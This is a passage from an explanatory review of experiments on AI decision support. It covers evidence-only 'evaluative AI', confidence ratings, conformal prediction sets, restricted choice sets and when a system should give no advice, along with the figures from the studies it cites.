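The evidence-only design did better in an earlier study, where users could easily see what the evidence meant. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, had people decide which of two pictured meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each participant encountered each of eight nutritional facts three times, first in a test, then with help from a simulated AI, and finally in another test. The AI was always right, although participants were told that it sometimes erred.

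The gains in the table are shares of the possible improvement, so a rise from 50% to 75% correct counts as 0.5. Each form of AI help had its own experiment, with 221 to 268 people.

| Help | Gain while help was available | Gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 |
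| No AI, told only whether the answer was correct | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.14 to 0.19 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's immediate answers, but only the explanation on its own taught them more than simple feedback did. Repeating the experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who read "avocados are a significant source of fat" remember the fact because they have to use it to work out which meal it favours, while people who also see the answer can skip that step.

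People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the explanations alone (0.39) than others did (0.26). The final test came minutes after the help, so the study can't show how long the learning lasts. It also can't show what a wrong explanation would do, because none of the explanations were misleading. The 2026 experiment on health claims described earlier found no lasting benefit from starting with the evidence.

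The two studies differ in how much work it takes to connect the evidence to an answer. A fact about avocados points directly to the plate with avocado on it. In the house-price task, readers see a set of bars for an unnamed price and have to guess the price before they can use the bars, which may explain why under-reliance reached 41%.

### Later tests of evaluative AI

An independent test of evaluative AI found no benefit. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. The help came from a statistical model that was right in 15 of 20 cases. Kornowicz set only four tasks and paid a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy, to imitate rare decisions with something at stake.

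| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation with evidence for and against | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The version in the last row is closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst score. The groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.154). The gap between the best and worst groups is about three times its standard error, but it is the largest of ten possible comparisons, so it is only weak evidence of harm.

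Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025), in *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, found mixed results in a simulated search for illegal fishing. Their 275 participants judged where a ship was heading and whether to send the coast guard, helped by a system that was right half the time. When judging the destination, people who saw evidence for and against each port relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw a prediction with an explanation, but made more mistakes when the system was right. People who saw the evidence did better than people who saw only a prediction in the three hardest of the six scenarios, and worse in the other three. For the decision to send the coast guard, neither showing evidence nor giving a prediction was consistently better.

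Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested how much evidence people need before they accept that a theme is present in a set of words. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, with help from GPT-4 outputs that were right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between designs, but people who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence. On a scale where 0 means missing real themes as often as accepting false ones, and higher values mean more caution, the baseline score was 1.16. Recommendations lowered the score by 0.19, or by 0.34 when they came with explanations. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance.

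Benk and Miller's participants were very cautious to begin with, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on which error is worse. A lower threshold helps a doctor who must not miss a treatable cancer, but it is dangerous when a forensic analyst might accuse the wrong person.

### Three objections

Evaluative AI takes more effort, as Miller concedes. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 48.5 seconds per decision without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one. It does not always take longer, though. Le and colleagues found no difference, and Alshehri and colleagues found that people took 15% longer with predictions and their probabilities than with evidence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) gives the usual reply that the effort can be worthwhile in fields such as medicine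 and law, where mistakes are serious and the expert has time. That is plausible, but these experiments used members of the public, and the two that found longer decision times found no gain in accuracy.

People may also avoid the effort by ignoring the evidence. Only 63% of Kornowicz's participants opened it in every round when they had to ask for it. Miller expects people to engage more when they control which options to explore, but Le and colleagues found no significant difference in how much in control participants felt between those who saw a prediction and those who explored all three prices. Opening the evidence also doesn't guarantee that people use it well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking study in which people also saw an AI's prediction, 64% of the 208 participants opened both source documents for every claim. They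 still followed 36% of the wrong predictions.

A second objection is that users who choose which hypothesis to examine may look only for support for what they already believe. Showing the evidence for and against each hypothesis partly guards against this, and Kornowicz found that most people who opened one side opened the other within seconds. It helps less when a user never asks about the right hypothesis. Miller's tool highlights several likely diagnoses to address this, but that brings back some of the steering he wanted to avoid.

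The third objection is that hiding a good recommendation throws away its benefit. The figures from Le and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when that loss outweighs the gain. Let q be the share of cases in which the model is right. Hiding its prediction cost 6.6 points of agreement when it was right and saved 20.6 points when it was wrong, so the two balance when

6.6 × q = 20.6 × (1 − q), which gives q ≈ 0.76.

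If people behaved the same way with a better model, hiding the prediction would do more harm than good once the model was right in over three quarters of cases. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong price may still pick another wrong one.

The experiments fit this pattern. Evaluative AI reduced over-reliance in the two studies where the AI was right half the time, but didn't improve accuracy where the AI was right in 70% or 75% of cases. Four studies with different tasks can't establish an accuracy threshold, but they suggest that the case for evaluative AI is strongest where the recommendation is poor. Miller would reply that users rarely know in advance how good a recommendation is in a given case, and that a rare, serious error can matter more than many small gains.

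### Adding the opposing case to a recommendation

A less drastic change keeps the recommendation and adds arguments against it. These can name weaknesses of the recommended option, as the two-sided film explanations did, or argue for a different answer, as a dissenting explanation does. Two of the experiments above included something similar. Kornowicz's participants did no better with a recommendation and evidence on both sides than with no help. Benk and Miller let one group explore alternative interpretations beside the recommendation, and its threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as with the recommendation alone. Neither result suggests that showing the opposing case alongside a recommendation cancels the recommendation's influence.

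Language models can easily write a case for any option. Making the case for one side more persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that more persuasive explanations increased reliance on the AI and lengthened response times without improving accuracy. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they read persuasive explanations than when they read neutral ones or saw only the prediction.

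Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues built EADS, a framework in which a language model describes the pros, cons and neutral aspects of each alternative. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal basis in computational argumentation, with several models that draw on different sources and debate the hypotheses. It is a position paper and reports no test with users.

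Weight of evidence puts a number on each finding, an advantage that prose arguments lose. If the evidence favours one diagnosis by 20 to 1, a fluent paragraph for each side can make the choice look even. Kornowicz avoided some of this problem by using GPT-4o only to put calculated figures into words, below a chart of the same figures. A model that chooses its own arguments is not constrained by such figures, and readers may not be able to tell from the text that an answer is wrong, as the earlier test of GPT-4o on factual questions showed.

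## Sets of answers, confidence and the option of no advice

Arguments for and against each option can hide how strong the case is overall. A designer can instead make the advice itself show uncertainty by having the system state a level of confidence, return several answers that might be right, or give no recommendation when the decision is too close.

### What a confidence figure tells the user

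Suppose three systems each give 100 recommendations and are right in 75.

| System | Stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% in 50 cases, 60% in the other 50 | 45 and 30 |
| B | 75% in all 100 cases | 75 |
| C | 99% in 50 cases, 80% in the other 50 | 45 and 30 |

Systems A and B are both calibrated, because each confidence figure matches how often the recommendations given that figure are right. But B gives the same figure every time, so it can't help a user decide which recommendation to doubt. C is overconfident, yet its figures separate more reliable recommendations from less reliable ones as well as A's do.

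That ability to separate cases is called discrimination. A common measure of it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A and C both score 0.70, while B scores 0.50, the score expected from assigning confidence at random.

Users need both properties. In the earlier landing example, a good landing is worth 1, a bad one −3 and an abort 0, so landing is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 75%. A commander who believes C's "80%" will land in cases where the true chance is 60%, for an expected value of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6.

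### Choosing the more confident of human and AI

*Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues, 2025) tested how the quality of an AI's confidence ratings affects the people who see them. In each of 100 trials, participants steered two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which one responded with less delay. They rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw the AI's answer and rating, and could then change their own answer.

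The simulated AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence ratings came from earlier human participants. One version used ratings from people whose confidence tracked their accuracy, and the other used ratings from people whose confidence barely did. Nguyen and colleagues call the versions well and poorly calibrated, but they sorted people by AUROC, so they varied discrimination rather than calibration.

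| | Better ratings | Worse ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 42.5% | 28.4% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 11.0% | 25.6% |

These results come from the 80 of 100 participants who passed checks on accuracy and attention. The paper describes the percentages as shares of all changes, but with only two robots to choose from, those shares would have to total 100%, and they total about 54%. The size of the effect is therefore unclear, although its direction is clear.

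Nguyen and colleagues also tried a rule that makes the final decision instead of the person. When human and AI disagree, the rule adopts the answer given with more confidence. With the better ratings, it was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 60.2% for participants' own final answers. Elsewhere the paper gives 75.0% for the same condition. The lower figure probably covers disagreements only. If two independent parties are each right 70% of the time, they are both right in 49% of trials and disagree in 42%, so the rule would be right in about 76% of all trials (0.49 + 0.42 × 0.643). If so, the rule beat the participants by less than two points over all trials.

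With the worse ratings, the rule was right 70.5% of the time, about as often as the person or the AI alone. The rule also assumes that the person judges first and that a "3" from the person means the same as a "3" from the AI.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, describe a study in which people predicted incomes better when they saw estimates of both their own confidence and the AI's. The researchers also mention a proposal to adjust the displayed confidence so that people rely on the AI at the right times, but object that this deliberately misleads users.

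One method teaches users when to rely on an AI by describing types of cases instead of rating each case. An algorithm searches past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI when they shouldn't have, or ignored it when it was right. A language model describes each group, and users study the descriptions before they start work. This training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people had to spot traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where showing only "rely" or "ignore" beside each question made people less accurate.

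### How a prediction set is made

A prediction set is a list of answers that might be right. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how long each list should be. It works with any model that gives a probability to every possible answer, even if those probabilities are badly calibrated:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that the model did not train on.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
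3. Choose an error rate, α, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are nine held-out cases and α is 20%. The model gave the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. Any answer with a probability of at least 0.30 therefore enters the set.

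| New case | Probabilities of diagnoses A, B, C, D | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | A |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | empty |

If the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among them. With this threshold, the set contains the right answer if the score falls in one of the lowest eight positions, which has a probability of 80%. This probability is called coverage.

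### What the guarantee does not promise

Coverage is an average over cases. In case 3 above, the set has no chance of containing the right answer, although the method has 80% coverage. Less obvious failures are more dangerous. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are easy to diagnose and 20 are difficult, and the sets contain the right answer for 78 of the easy patients and 12 of the difficult ones. Coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for the difficult patients, where a doctor most needs help.

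Published explanations often treat the confidence level as a probability for a single case, which the method doesn't support. For example, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set of two diseases at the 95% level as meaning that this patient has one of them with 95% probability.

The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of held-out cases that the designer might have collected. With only nine cases, the true coverage of the threshold in the example could easily be 65% or 95%. The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the old ones, as in a landing in weather new to the system.

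A set doesn't rank its members either. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a decision-maker to use a set is not well defined. A commander can compare a calibrated probability of landing safely with the 75% needed, but can't make that comparison with a set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe".

### People choosing with the help of sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with three tasks and 50 online participants in each condition. Participants worked without help, always saw the model's three most likely answers, or saw a conformal set whose length varied. Both kinds of set had about the same coverage, and participants could give answers outside them. The last two columns give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, in standard deviations.

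| Task | Model alone | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Types of name in sentences | 91.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains are statistically significant. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. On the emotions task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three answers. The model alone was more accurate than people with sets on that task and on the names task.

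No group saw the model's single best answer, so the trial can't show that a set is better advice than an ordinary recommendation. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites evidence that sets can do better than single answers. But Cresswell and colleagues object that one earlier comparison by Babbar and colleagues used images picked to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong.

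Conformal sets helped users most when they contained only one answer, and a set with one answer looks the same as a plain recommendation. Their advantage over a plain recommendation may come from the sets with several answers, because users can tell from a longer list that the case is difficult. People without help also found those cases harder.

Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one. On the emotions task, both figures were 92%. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that users can tell from a set's length when to trust it. The matching rates are weak evidence for this, because someone who chooses an answer outside the set 8% of the time may do so when the set contains the right one. People given the model's sets tended to do worse than people without help on photographs of objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages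 and batteries.

### Restricting users to the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared two versions of a system that shows users a set of possible answers. The strict version made users choose from the set, while the lenient one also let them choose "Other" and give an answer from outside it. The 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about noisy pictures of 16 kinds of object. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. The strict version gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every setting of α that worked reasonably well.

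Limiting users to the answers in the set can help them get more right. Suppose, using invented figures, that the set contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases. Choosing an answer outside the set can then help in at most five. If users answer two of those five correctly, but leave the set in three cases where they would otherwise have picked the right answer from it, they get one fewer right overall.

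Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer a similar explanation. In the lenient version, people failed when the set contained the right answer more often than they succeeded when it didn't. That comparison overstates the harm from choosing outside the set, because some of the failures were wrong answers chosen from inside it, which the strict version also allows. The difference in accuracy between the two versions doesn't depend on this comparison.

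The strict version, in which users must choose from the set, improves accuracy because they no longer have to decide when to override the system, which people do badly. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) gives this as the reason for the restriction. When the set has only one member, the user has nothing left to decide. If the set omits the correct answer, the user will be wrong however good their own judgement, so over-reliance in these cases is 100% by design. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses the harm to users who would have been right on their own.

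A later experiment shows that the best setting may leave users little choice. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people fought a simulated forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out. An AI trained on the game scored every square from 0 to 1, and players could choose only squares that scored close enough to the best one. A single parameter set the permitted gap, from 0 (the AI decides) to 1 (the player chooses freely).

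Players did best with a gap of about 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The score counts squares lost to fire, so the AI alone must have cut losses by about 28% compared with players with a free choice. The choices left to the players added the last point or two, a real but small part of the total gain.

Restricting people's options can also affect how they feel about the work. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people took over from an autonomous drone in ten emergencies, with one, two, four or six of the six possible actions available. A right action was always available in the nine scored rounds, so people with only one action were nearly always right. They also decided faster. But they felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both gaps grew over the session.

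Reducing six actions to two did not clearly raise accuracy in the overall comparison. The wrong actions that remained were those that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so the reduction mainly removed mistakes that few people would have made. Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate. But they learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, so feeling autonomous may have been a result of their success rather than a cause of it.

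### When there are only two answers

A set can convey little about a decision between executing and aborting. A set containing one action is an ordinary recommendation, and a set containing both amounts to no advice, so even a strict version does not restrict the user. With the threshold in the worked example, probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 lead to a recommendation, while 0.60 and 0.40 lead to none. For binary recommendations, the practical issue is therefore when the system should recommend anything at all.

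McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, a paper they revised in November 2026, model a system that recommends one action, the other, or neither. They use hiring as the example. The manager knows things about an applicant that the system doesn't, and the system has data that the manager can't see. They classify responses by what the manager would do under each kind of advice:

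| Response | Advice: "don't hire" | No advice | Advice: "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | own choice | own choice | own choice |
| Comply | rejects | own choice | hires |
| Defy | hires | own choice | rejects |
| Change | reverses own choice | own choice | reverses own choice |

The same manager may comply for one applicant and ignore the advice for the next. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that advice never pushes people away from the recommended action, which rules out "defy" and "change". A recommendation then makes a difference only when the manager would comply and would otherwise have chosen the opposite. A "hire" recommendation is useful if the applicants hired because of it are mostly good. Its accuracy for applicants the manager would have hired anyway does not affect its usefulness.

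### The hiring experiment

In the experiment, 1,083 online participants each decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the system had the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All participants could see a chart of which combinations of role and type were good. All engineers were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A participant who made perfect use of either the role or the type alone would decide correctly 76% of the time.

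Four systems gave different advice. In the table, the "sensible user" hires every engineer and follows the advice on everyone else. When there is no advice, this user hires sales applicants and rejects communications applicants. The sensible user's figures are calculated from the pool of applicants, and the last column shows what participants achieved.

| System | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Sensible user | Participants |
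|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | – | – | – | – | 76% | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 84% | 76.2% |
| Triage | reject | no advice | hire | hire | 92% | 78.8% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 88% | 81.6% |
| Complementary triage | reject | no advice | hire | reject | 96% | 80.1% |

The predictive system gives the advice that would be most accurate if users always followed it. The complementary system differs only for type E. Three of the five applicants of that type are good, so the predictive system advises "hire". But two of the good applicants are engineers, whom participants could recognise without help, and only one of the other three applicants is good, so the complementary system advises "reject". This change raised participants' accuracy by more than five points, although it lowers the system's own accuracy from 76% to 72%.

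Giving no advice on types B and C added 2.6 points to the predictive system, a clear gain, and took 1.5 points from the complementary one, a loss that could be chance. A sensible user would have gained eight points in both cases, because the role alone is enough to sort those applicants correctly. Without advice, however, real participants hired people roughly in proportion to how many in that role were good, instead of always making the choice more likely to be right.

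Participants also had to understand the system to benefit when it gave no advice. Of the 961 who received advice, 376 failed at least one question about how their system worked. The differences between systems mostly disappeared among those 376 and were larger among the rest.

### When silence helps

McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule for staying silent from users' past unaided decisions. Consider similar applicants whom users rejected on their own, and let m be the share of them who were good. A "hire" recommendation will reverse some of these rejections. Suppose users are κ times as likely to comply when their rejection was a mistake as when it was right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the recommendation helps on balance when

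κ × m > 1 − m, or m > 1 ÷ (1 + κ).

If users comply blindly (κ = 1), the system should give advice only when they are wrong more than half the time. If they are three times as likely to accept a correction they need as one they don't, it should give advice once they are wrong a quarter of the time.

When one error is worse than the other, the two recommendations need different thresholds. With the earlier values for a landing, the loss from a bad landing is three times the loss from a missed one. For users who comply blindly, the system should recommend "execute" only where more than 75% of their aborts are mistakes, but "abort" where more than 25% of their landings are mistakes.

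A designer can learn m from users' unaided decisions, but not κ. Applied to the experiment's control group with κ = 1, the rule would recommend hiring types B to E and give no advice on type A. This is close to the advice of the predictive system, the weakest of the four. The rule gives the complementary system's advice only when κ is above about 4. To learn how selectively users comply, a designer has to show them advice and record what they do.

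McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also propose assigning several systems to cases at random and keeping the advice that led to the best outcomes for each type of case. This assumes that people respond to the same advice in the same way whichever system produced it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen that casts some doubt on this assumption, since people relied more on advice when the system sometimes withheld it. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, which a large employer may have but the planners of a single landing do not.
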